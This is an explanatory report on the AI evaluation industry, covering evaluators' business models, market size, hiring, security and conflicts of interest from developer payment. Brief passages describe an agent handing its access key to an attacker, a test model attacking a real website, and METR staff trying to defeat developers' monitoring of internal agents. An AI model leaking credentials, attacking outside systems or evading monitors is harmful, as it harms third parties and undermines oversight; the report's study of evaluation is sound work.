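Evaluation firms that sell software depend less on new model launches. A customer with an AI agent changes its instructions, tools or underlying model many times a year, and each change might break something. Software that tests the agent after every change, or monitors it while it works, can bring in money throughout the year. According to Sacra's *Vals AI research-driven quality infrastructure*, use of such a product grows with the number of models and tests, so the evaluator can earn more from existing customers. Vals has begun to offer this kind of software with Vals Smith, which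 lets customers turn their own code into a coding test. Apollo has taken a similar approach with its agent-monitoring software.

This business has many competitors, and some are free, such as Langfuse, an open-source product that customers can run on their own computers. Asked which evaluation vendor is best, the consultant Hamel (2025, *Q*) answers that the leading products are very similar and that clients choose mainly on the quality of support. That can help a small firm that answers customers quickly, but support takes staff time, which brings back some of the costs of custom work.

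Developers sell evaluation tools too. Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk* notes that OpenAI offers one to programmers who build on its models, and that Google includes evaluations in its platform for business agents. A bank that already uses Google's platform can switch on Google's evaluations without approving a new supplier. An outside firm would first have to satisfy the bank's security and legal departments, especially if the tests used customers' financial records. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals* points out that Vals works with similarly sensitive material, including legal files and health documents.

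Developers' built-in evaluation tools are a weak basis for choosing between developers, because Google, for example, has an interest in whether its model beats OpenAI's. An independent firm such as Vals can test both. The best market for such a firm may therefore be customers that use several developers' models or need to show the results to somebody else.

### The case against evaluation start-ups

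Liao saw no independent evaluation start-up succeed through several waves of generative AI, except in safety testing. The essay's main commercial argument is that possible customers fall into two groups, and neither needs to buy tests. The first group can write its own tests. It includes developers that train models, which already do so, and companies with engineers skilled enough to understand a benchmark result. The second group is companies without such engineers, which want a product that solves their problem and have little use for a table of scores.

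A company selling a customer-service agent, for instance, cares whether the agent gives correct refunds, and it can't learn that from a 4-point difference between two models on a reasoning benchmark. *evals are a scam and were being gaslit*, a harsher essay, argues that vendors can't supply the expertise a customer needs about its own product. The argument is strong against general benchmarks but weaker against a firm that employs doctors or lawyers to judge work that a software company's engineers can't.

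Liao also thinks good evaluators can earn more elsewhere. The skills needed to collect and check test data apply to *post-training*, the later training that turns a general model into a useful product. An evaluation needs far less data than post-training and earns only what the contract pays, while a successful round of post-training can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An evaluator that charges $1 million for a test therefore competes for staff with companies that can make far more from the same people.

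Since Liao wrote the essay in May 2025, several commercial evaluators have grown. Vals is the clearest test of the argument because much of its work is outside safety. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $40 million in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Its chief executive told CNBC that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 over 2026. The company also reported that its revenue had grown to eight times its 2025 total and that its customer count had doubled.

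Vals did not publish the revenue itself, so the eightfold increase doesn't show whether the firm is profitable. An eightfold increase from $500,000 in 2025 would bring revenue to $4 million, while the same increase from $3 million would bring it to $24 million. Thirty people at METR's rate of $300,000 each would cost about $9 million a year, which would mean a large loss in the first case and a healthy profit in the second. Even without any customers, the $40 million funding round would pay for 30 people for more than four years, so Vals has time to find out whether Liao was right.

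Arena, formerly LMArena, shows people two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It uses the traffic from its public rankings to sell private evaluations. In January 2026 the company announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and said these evaluations were bringing in money at a rate of more than $30 million a year. That rate was projected from a short period of sales, and the service, only a few months old, hadn't yet earned $30 million. The sales are still good evidence against Liao's claim that developers won't pay outsiders, since few developers could gather so many people's opinions of their rivals' models.

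Investors have also backed narrower products. Coval, which sells software for testing AI voice agents, has raised $31 million since 2024, including $28 million in July 2026, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026). This fits Liao's view that customers want a finished product, since a company that runs a telephone agent can use Coval without learning how to design a benchmark.

Irregular and Gray Swan belong to the safety niche that Liao exempted. The $1.5 billion valuation that Irregular was seeking reflects investors' expectations of its future earnings rather than its current ones. Gray Swan's red-teaming contest may be one way to keep a test fresh. Participants keep inventing attacks, so a developer that fixes last month's weaknesses still has a reason to come back. Arena has a similar advantage because new users keep asking new questions. A firm with a fixed set of questions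 has to pay for new ones itself.

These companies show that Liao was too pessimistic about demand, but not yet that many small firms can make a profit. This is because companies that raise large sums attract the attention, and a start-up that closes for lack of customers may never announce it.

### How big is the market?

Government estimates make AI assurance look like a large industry. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms supplied it in the UK, employing about 12,600 people on the work and producing £1.01 billion of *gross value added*. This is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it, so it is smaller than their revenue.

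Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in assurance. Of the rest, 225 were AI developers, 182 had other main businesses, and 33 were companies checking AI for their own use. The 84 specialists produced about £360 million of the total, an average of £4.3 million each. Most were small, so a few larger firms probably account for much of that sum. The specialists' main customers were in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and they sold consultancy and training as well as technical tests. The figures exclude non-profits.

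The count also depends heavily on the definition. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 companies but also gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same 2024 analysis. It adds that independent suppliers are a fairly small part of the market, so much less than the full £1.01 billion is available to evaluators like Vals or Irregular.

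| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK market in 2024 | £1.01 billion | Estimated value added by 524 firms |
| UK market in 2035, first forecast | £6.53 billion | Growth of the previous five years continues |
| UK market in 2035, second forecast | More than £18.8 billion | Barriers to using AI fall |

The first forecast, from the consultancy Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, assumes that the market keeps growing at a similar rate to the previous five years. That is about 18 per cent a year from 2024 to 2035. New markets often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing, so five years of fast growth are weak evidence about the next 11. The second forecast, published only ten months later, implies growth of about 30 per cent a year and gives a market almost three times as large. The difference comes from a more optimistic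 assumption about how widely companies will use AI.

DSIT also estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more if they understood the risks and the services on offer. That range is too wide to base hiring decisions on. A start-up would learn more by asking 20 potential customers what they paid for testing last year.

### Finding qualified staff

Even a firm with enough customers may struggle to hire staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people had the right skills to staff a strict system like the one Massachusetts has proposed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute thought a concerted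 effort could solve the problem.

A small firm has particular trouble covering the range of skills an audit needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If nobody on the audit team understands how the developer collects its training data, for example, the team can't audit that work. If he is right, a firm of 12 could hardly audit a large developer on its own, but it could still examine one well-defined question, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

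People who check policies and records are also scarce, though companies can train more of them fairly quickly. Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a search in India for consultants to assess how a technology company used AI. The recruiters found only a handful of people already doing that work, and those with deeper experience were expensive. They put forward mainly people from privacy and risk management, whom the client then trained, and later searches went much faster. This single search for governance staff is little evidence of how long it takes to train someone to find hidden misbehaviour in an advanced model, which probably requires years of technical experience.

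Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Representative Don Beyer were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the verification while private organisations built up their capacity. That would prevent a sudden rush for staff, but start-ups would have to wait longer for some of the work.

### Protecting developers' secrets

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target for thieves. It may hold login details for a model without safeguards, records of what the model can do, and information about how the developer trained it. All this might be easier to steal from a start-up than from the developer.

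METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some of its precautions. Staff log in with a method designed to resist phishing, mostly from devices METR has approved, and automated systems look for signs of a break-in. Only people evaluating a model can see its output, and they refer to it by a codename even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and outside experts review METR's security. In a firm of ten people, restricting who can see a model's output could stop the best person for a problem from helping to solve it.

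METR published this description in February 2026 and suffered the first of two security incidents the following month. One of its researchers had set up an application on a personal cloud server to run AI agents, and a coding error silently turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the application and asked an agent for its access key to publicly available models, which the agent provided. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks (METR, 2026).

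METR's own evaluations use so much computing that the extra activity didn't stand out. The developer had given METR free access, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the problem, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. If the 12-person start-up were paying for its own access, a $600,000 loss would equal a sixth of its annual costs.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results. The database should have contained only results from less sensitive models, but it also included some from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the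 flaw or seen any private data.

METR temporarily shut down almost all its public services and later separated them from its internal systems. It also hired a head of security, bought more help from consultants and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Two security employees are a small part of a staff of nearly 50, but they would be a sixth of a 12-person start-up. This is one reason a firm might grow before taking on work with unreleased models, or test only models that anyone can use.

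A testing firm can also harm somebody outside the contract. According to OpenAI, Irregular accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model attacked a real website whose address matched the made-up name of its target. A firm that causes such an accident might have to compensate the website's owner, in addition to any liability for a flawed report, and it can't assume that ordinary business insurance will cover either.

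### Non-profits and large consultancies

Non-profits such as METR do some of the most prestigious work for free. Donors and other funders committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, more than Vals has raised from investors since it was founded. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and in October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. A start-up might have hoped to sell short, specialised projects like these to start working with a developer.

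But METR can't take every job, and a non-profit whose donors care about catastrophic risks has little reason to test a bank's chatbot. Commercial firms have the clearest opportunity in work that is too ordinary to interest donors but too specialised for customers to do themselves. Non-profits can also help these firms by publishing methods that a start-up can use without paying for the research.

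Large consultancies and assessment firms compete more directly with small evaluators for ordinary business customers. Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, also sells accredited AI assurance, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Its existing customers can add an AI assessment to the services they already buy. Large firms can also move staff between projects, while a start-up has to pay its testers even when they have no work.

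As with the Illinois audits, a small specialist may do better as a subcontractor, leaving the contract, insurance and sales to a consultancy. It gives up part of the fee and may never deal directly with the customer, but it can keep more of its staff on technical work. If working through a consultancy freed one of the 12-person firm's three support staff for testing, the firm would have up to 12 more staff-months a year to sell.

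### When a larger company buys the evaluator

Investors in a start-up usually want to sell their shares eventually, and the most likely buyer may be a larger company. In August 2024 the networking and security company Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which made software for testing AI models and blocking attacks on them. Cisco then used the technology in its own security products. Customers could still buy the tests, and Cisco doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most advanced models, but the tests now came from a large vendor instead of an independent specialist.

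OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which it announced in March 2026, affects independence more directly. Promptfoo made widely used open-source software for red-teaming AI applications. A company that uses it to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now depends on a tool that OpenAI owns. Others can copy the open-source code and develop it themselves, so customers can keep the tests they already have. But customers who want a supplier that no AI developer owns will need to find someone else to keep the tests up to date.

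Buying a consultancy-style evaluator has a different effect, because such a firm mainly sells its employees' time. When Faculty became part of Accenture, its specialists could continue to test AI for outside customers, with support from a much larger sales force. If a developer bought such a firm and moved all its staff to internal projects, outside customers would immediately lose its services.

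A developer can get much the same result by hiring a start-up's staff without buying the company. Liao lists this among the ways large developers put pressure on evaluation start-ups. Liao also mentions three researchers who evaluated agents at Epoch AI and then left to found a company that builds training tools. If a start-up with nine testers lost the three who were its only biologists, it could no longer sell biology tests, even though six testers remained.

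## Does being paid by the company under test distort the findings?

It probably does, though the best evidence comes from pollution audits, car inspections and credit ratings rather than from AI. Under the *developer-pays model*, the company under test chooses its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. An evaluator that depends on being rehired has a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator can usually be lenient without lying. It can spend one week on elicitation instead of three, count only the model's first attempt at each task, or call a worrying result preliminary. Each choice can be reasonable, so readers would struggle to spot a biased one, and the evaluators may not notice the bias themselves.

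### The price of an unfavourable report

An evaluator that finds a serious problem can report it or play it down, and either choice can cost it money:

- Cost of an unfavourable report = chance of losing the client × future profit from that client
- Cost of a false favourable report = chance of exposure × profit lost from everyone else

If the evaluator cares only about money, it will report the problem when the second cost is larger than the first.

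The table compares three firms that each expect $2 million in future profit. It assumes a 30 per cent chance that an unhappy client leaves and a 10 per cent chance that a false report comes to light, in which case all the other clients leave.

| Firm | Cost of an unfavourable report | Cost of a false favourable report | Chance of exposure needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clients worth $1 million each | 30% × $1 million = $300,000 | 10% × $1 million = $100,000 | 30% |
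| Forty clients worth $50,000 each | 30% × $50,000 = $15,000 | 10% × $1.95 million = $195,000 | 0.8% |
| Forty clients, of which the one under test is worth $1 million | 30% × $1 million = $300,000 | 10% × $1 million = $100,000 | 30% |

The two-client firm ends up $200,000 worse off if it reports honestly than if it files a false report. The firm with forty equal clients is no bigger, but it ends up $180,000 better off by reporting honestly. The third firm also has forty clients, but one of them brings in half its profit, and having many clients doesn't protect the firm when the report is about that one.

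Nobody knows the true chance of exposure, so the last column is the most useful. For a firm with equal clients, the figure in that column is the chance of losing the client divided by the number of other clients. With a 30 per cent chance of losing the client, a hypothetical evaluator that worked equally for eight large developers would need a chance of exposure above 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 per cent.

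The formula leaves out professional pride, legal penalties and the fact that many people evaluate AI because its risks worry them. All of these favour honesty. But a customer can't easily observe an evaluator's motives, while it can ask how much of the evaluator's income comes from one developer.

### DeAngelo's argument about size

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo made the classic version of this argument in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). An auditor that already knows a company's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns extra profit by keeping the client. This gives it a reason to overlook a problem. But if it is caught, it forfeits the similar profits it earns from other clients, and a larger auditor has more of these to lose. DeAngelo concluded that clients and investors can reasonably expect better audits from larger firms, provided that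 no single client accounts for too much of the firm's profit.

This counts against a start-up with two customers, but a firm's size is an imperfect guide to its independence. A partner whose own bonus depends on one client may soften a report even if the firm has thousands of clients. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world when it audited the energy company Enron. It also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Andersen lost its other clients after the scandal, as DeAngelo's argument would predict, but the risk of losing them had not kept its auditors honest.

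The argument also assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. If they are all developers hoping for good results, some might not mind that an evaluator went easy on a competitor. Governments, business customers and insurers have more reason to drop such an evaluator. An evaluator that also sells to them therefore has more to lose from a false report than one that has the same number of clients but sells only to developers.

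### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, and they originally hired and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

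For *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $960 at the time) from a central fund. Technical staff from other institutions repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, usually within days. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to the auditors with the most accurate readings.

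Under the old rules, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, when 59 per cent actually did. Those two figures come from *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of reports falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent. Plants also cut their emissions by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

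Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more accurately at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Higher pay may have helped too. Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors told Duflo and colleagues that they had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Clients who paid their own auditors had thus rewarded leniency and driven some careful auditors out of the market.

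### Car inspections in New York

A fixed fee doesn't solve the problem if the customer still chooses the tester. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state set the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete by charging less, but they could still compete by passing cars that should have failed.

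The study compared facilities with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's age, model and mileage. For each extra rival, facilities passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The researchers didn't observe cheating directly, but two comparisons support their explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. The effect also appeared mainly in cars made before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

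Car-testing facilities had little to gain from the test fee; the valuable business was the servicing and repairs that came later. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, these cost more than $2,200 a year. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or software to a developer has a similar reason to keep its customer happy, even if the evaluation fee is small.

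Facilities less than a year old responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. New facilities with no rivals nearby were slightly stricter than average, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the leniency. New facilities needed to win customers quickly, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. An AI start-up with a few months of money left is under similar pressure.

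### A third credit-rating agency

Companies that sell bonds usually pay agencies to rate how likely the bonds are to be repaid. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by following the growth of a third agency, Fitch. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

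The two older agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had a larger share, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also predicted default less well. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

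One of Becker and Milbourn's explanations fits the formula well. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it for years. When a new competitor reduces those future profits, the agency has less to lose by inflating a rating. Another possibility is that companies shop around for the agency that will rate them best.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. The researchers looked for other causes and found none that fitted all their results, but their evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and considered the competing view that agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings.

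### What carries over to AI

The temptation to please a client who can leave doesn't depend on what the evaluator measures, so it should carry over to AI evaluation. The evidence on competition probably carries over too, which is a problem for governments that want more evaluators. Each new evaluator gives developers another place to go if they get a bad report, and leaves existing evaluators with less future profit to protect. A larger market could therefore produce worse reports if developers keep choosing their own evaluators. If somebody else chose, more evaluators would add capacity without that pressure.

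The Gujarat effect probably isn't the same size in AI evaluation, so it would be wrong to conclude that 29 per cent of favourable AI evaluations are false. A factory owner gains nothing from an accurate reading of excess pollution, but an AI developer often wants to know about flaws, because it would rather have a hired red-teamer break its safeguards than have a criminal do it after release. This is a good reason to trust private testing that helps a developer fix its model, but a weaker reason to trust a published verdict, which might delay a release or embarrass the company.

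AI evaluators also have fewer clients than New York's inspection facilities, so each client matters more. On the other hand, journalists and rival researchers examine reports on the best-known models, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice a bad report. Reports on obscure products get much less attention.

AI evaluations are also harder to check. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same methods a few days later. An AI evaluator may have tested a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. If another evaluator gets a worse result, better prompts or more computation might explain the difference, and the original evaluator can plausibly say it did its best with the time it had. In the formula, this lowers the chance of exposure and makes leniency safer for the evaluator.

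Evaluators can also feel this pressure without receiving a fee. METR and Redwood felt it when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face incident, because they stood to lose access.

### Faculty, Accenture and Anthropic

Faculty has been both a smaller independent firm and part of a much larger one, the two cases DeAngelo's argument compares. While independent, the British company worked for governments, defence organisations and health services, and helped build an early warning system for the National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. The UK government also gave it two of the AI safety contracts described earlier, worth about £786,000 together. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026).

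Six months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is in charge of the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Separately, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work.

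Even if all of Anthropic's planned $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be only about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture also has about 9,000 clients, many of which would be alarmed to learn that it had falsified a safety report. Losing an Anthropic contract of this size would have hurt Faculty much more when it was a start-up. On these figures, being bought by Accenture made Faculty more independent.

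But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on its Claude models. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). Accenture also belongs to a network of consultancies that help large companies use Claude, and Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that Anthropic is investing in programmes and funding for the network's members.

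Some of these ties favor honest findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would risk losing a major customer if it punished Accenture for an honest report. Accenture also needs to know about faults in Claude before it installs the model in its clients' systems.

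A damaging report from Faculty could still hurt Accenture even if Anthropic did not retaliate. If Faculty found that Claude deceived its users, some companies might cancel projects that Accenture's newly trained consultants were about to start. The formula leaves out this loss because it counts only the profit that the client can take away. Marc Warner would also be affected in both his jobs, as Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer.

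Investors seem to expect Accenture to gain far more than an evaluation fee from working closely with Anthropic. ABC Money reported that Accenture's shares rose 6.65 per cent around the announcement. Accenture's reported profit per share suggests that it has about 600 million shares, so the rise added more than $7 billion to its market value, though some of that may have had other causes.

The arrangement falls short of a standard that AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed in a public letter on the day of the announcement, though none of this shows that Faculty will soften its findings. Under the proposed standard, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies. Developers also should not own or govern evaluators, and no payment should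 depend on what an evaluator finds.

The rule on payment is weaker than it looks, because a contract can promise the same fee for good and bad results and still leave the developer free to hire another evaluator the following year. In the formula, the following year's profit tempts the evaluator.

Anthropic agrees that the arrangement is not ideal. It said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, this position comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

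### METR's donations and OpenAI's credits

METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and it pays for its embedded work at Anthropic itself. In 2024, it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR's *Updates* lists roughly $71 million in newer commitments, nearly five times what METR had hoped to spend on its three main lines of work in 2026, so no developer could shut it down by cancelling a contract.

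The free model access that METR gets from developers is still valuable, as the theft of its access key showed. METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It says it will disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove from its assessments.

Donors can also influence an evaluator. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more likely to give again after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. This would push findings in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. METR's critics have focused on its personal ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, which raise a different problem from payment.

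OpenAI offers outside assessors payment or credits for using its models, and some, such as Transluce, decline the money. Credits are a weaker temptation than cash because an evaluator can't use them to pay salaries or investors. But an evaluator that relies on one developer's credits for all its research would struggle to continue that research if the credits stopped. A developer could reduce this pressure by granting enough credits for the whole assessment at the start and giving up the right to cancel them.

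A start-up can rarely refuse all payment from developers unless it has government contracts, other customers or very patient investors. The alternatives below would let it earn money from evaluating developers while reducing their power over its income.

### Pooled funds

Developers could pay into a shared fund that hires the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. If eight developers paid the lower amount, the fund would have $80 million a year, about four times the estimated cost of the work under the Massachusetts proposal, the strictest of the three American measures compared earlier.

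The fund would choose the evaluator and pay it. An unhappy developer could complain but couldn't switch to another evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competition authorities might object if rival companies managed a shared purchasing scheme.

However, the fund might leave evaluators with one very powerful customer. If it provided nearly all of a start-up's income, falling out with the fund's managers would be worse than losing any single developer as a customer. Developers could also threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the fund's choices. A law that made contributions compulsory would remove that threat. Several people with separate terms of office could share the decisions, so that no one manager could put an evaluator out of business.

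### Public money

A government could pay for evaluations from taxes or from a fee on developers, and a safety institute or regulator would choose the evaluator. This breaks the evaluator's commercial link with the developer most completely. The EU AI Office and the UK's AISI already buy some of their testing this way.

But governments have interests of their own. A government that wants its country's developers to succeed, or uses their models in its own departments, may not welcome a finding that delays a release. A new administration can also cut the budget or come to distrust a particular group of evaluators, as the Trump administration did for a time. Small firms would have to go through public tenders, which are costly and slow. Contracts with several public bodies that have separate budgets would give an evaluator some protection, since it could lose one and keep the others.

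More public testing doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues arranged for government teams to visit about half the plants more often. The average number of inspections more than doubled, and the regulator issued more citations. But in a preliminary analysis, the researchers found no significant fall in pollution, probably because most citations didn't lead to costly penalties.

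### Random assignment

Under random assignment, neither the developer nor the evaluator chooses the other. Gujarat adopted this approach statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, and the plants pay a fixed fee. The companies under test still pay but can't pick a friendly auditor. As long as nobody interferes with the draw, an auditor can't lose its next job by reporting honestly.

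Choosing an evaluator by random draw works best when many evaluators can do the same job, which is seldom true in AI. Sending a biology laboratory to test cyber abilities would be useless. Suppose ten evaluators belong to a national scheme, but only four can test for cyberattacks and one of those already works for the developer's main rival. That leaves three to draw from, and if two of them are busy, only one is available. The scheme would need a separate list for each subject, with enough firms on each.

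A developer would also have to give sensitive access to an evaluator it hadn't chosen. It might reasonably insist on security checks, but it could then use them to reject the most demanding evaluators, so the body running the draw should decide whether an objection is valid. A start-up could get work without a sales team or a famous name. Doing better work wouldn't bring it more clients, but the scheme could pay more for accuracy, as the researchers did in the second year in Gujarat.

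### Fixed terms

A developer could hire an evaluator for a fixed period and give up the right to dismiss it early or renew the contract. The developer would still choose the evaluator, but a negative report would no longer affect the evaluator's income from that developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating evaluators after a set period, and note that companies listed in the United Kingdom already have to change their auditors.

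Changing evaluators wastes some of what they learn. If a new team needs two months to understand a developer's systems, that takes up a sixth of a one-year term but only an eighteenth of a three-year term. The developer also has to find a qualified replacement each time, and with only a few dozen evaluators in the world, it could soon run out of good ones. A small firm would lose a large part of its income when its term ended, but it would know the date in advance and have time to look for other work.

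Rotating evaluators isn't enough by itself to prevent distorted findings. Gujarat's auditors had a three-year limit at each plant, and many still filed false reports. Each plant hired its next auditor from the same market, so a strict auditor could lose work to a lenient one. An AI evaluator that has to leave one developer will probably hope to work for another, and a reputation for being difficult could hurt its chances.

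### Repeat checks by a second tester

A second evaluator can repeat part of the work, which raises the chance that distorted findings will be caught, whereas the other remedies mainly reduce the client's power. A government body or pooled fund should choose the second evaluator and decide which reports to check, because a developer could choose another lenient firm. The first evaluator should know that its report might be checked, but not whether it will be.

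The firm with two equal clients faced a 10 per cent chance of exposure and needed a 30 per cent chance for honesty to be more profitable. If a second evaluator repeated one report in five and caught a false one half the time, the total chance would rise only to about 19 per cent. The scheme could make honesty more profitable by repeating nearly half of all reports, or by repeating one in five and adding a penalty of about $580,000 for a false one. For the firm with forty equal clients, the original chance of exposure was already high enough.

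Repeating an evaluation is expensive. At the prices assumed in the earlier market estimate, an assessment the size of Apollo's at OpenAI would cost $720,000. Fully repeating one in five such assessments would add an average of $144,000 to the cost of each. In Gujarat, the checks added about $180 per plant per year. A second AI evaluator could save money by repeating only the most important test, or by checking the first evaluator's records for signs that it gave up too early.

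The penalty is hard to apply fairly because two honest evaluators can disagree. If the second gets a model to break into a network and the first did not, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled. Punishing every difference would encourage evaluators to copy one another's methods and avoid difficult tests, and a start-up could go bankrupt over an honest mistake. It would be safer to punish only evaluators who hid results or misdescribed what they did, which a checker can establish from the test records, and to give weak but honest evaluators less work in future.

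## Which other ties can compromise an evaluator?

METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but critics still question its independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, singled out METR as suitable to monitor AI developers from the inside. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was among those who objected to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reported. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, found that some White House officials and AI executives had similar doubts about safety evaluators in general.

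### Former colleagues

Several people at METR used to work for the companies it now assesses. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Curi reported in mid-September that another Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. A month later, six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

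A developer's former employee may accept an explanation that a stranger would check. Suppose the records of a training run have a two-day gap, and an engineer says routine maintenance caused it. An evaluator who used to work with that engineer, and has seen many harmless gaps, may move on without checking. That will usually be right, but the evaluator could miss a gap that matters. Someone who left a developer on bad terms might be too suspicious, and someone who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to keep its managers happy.

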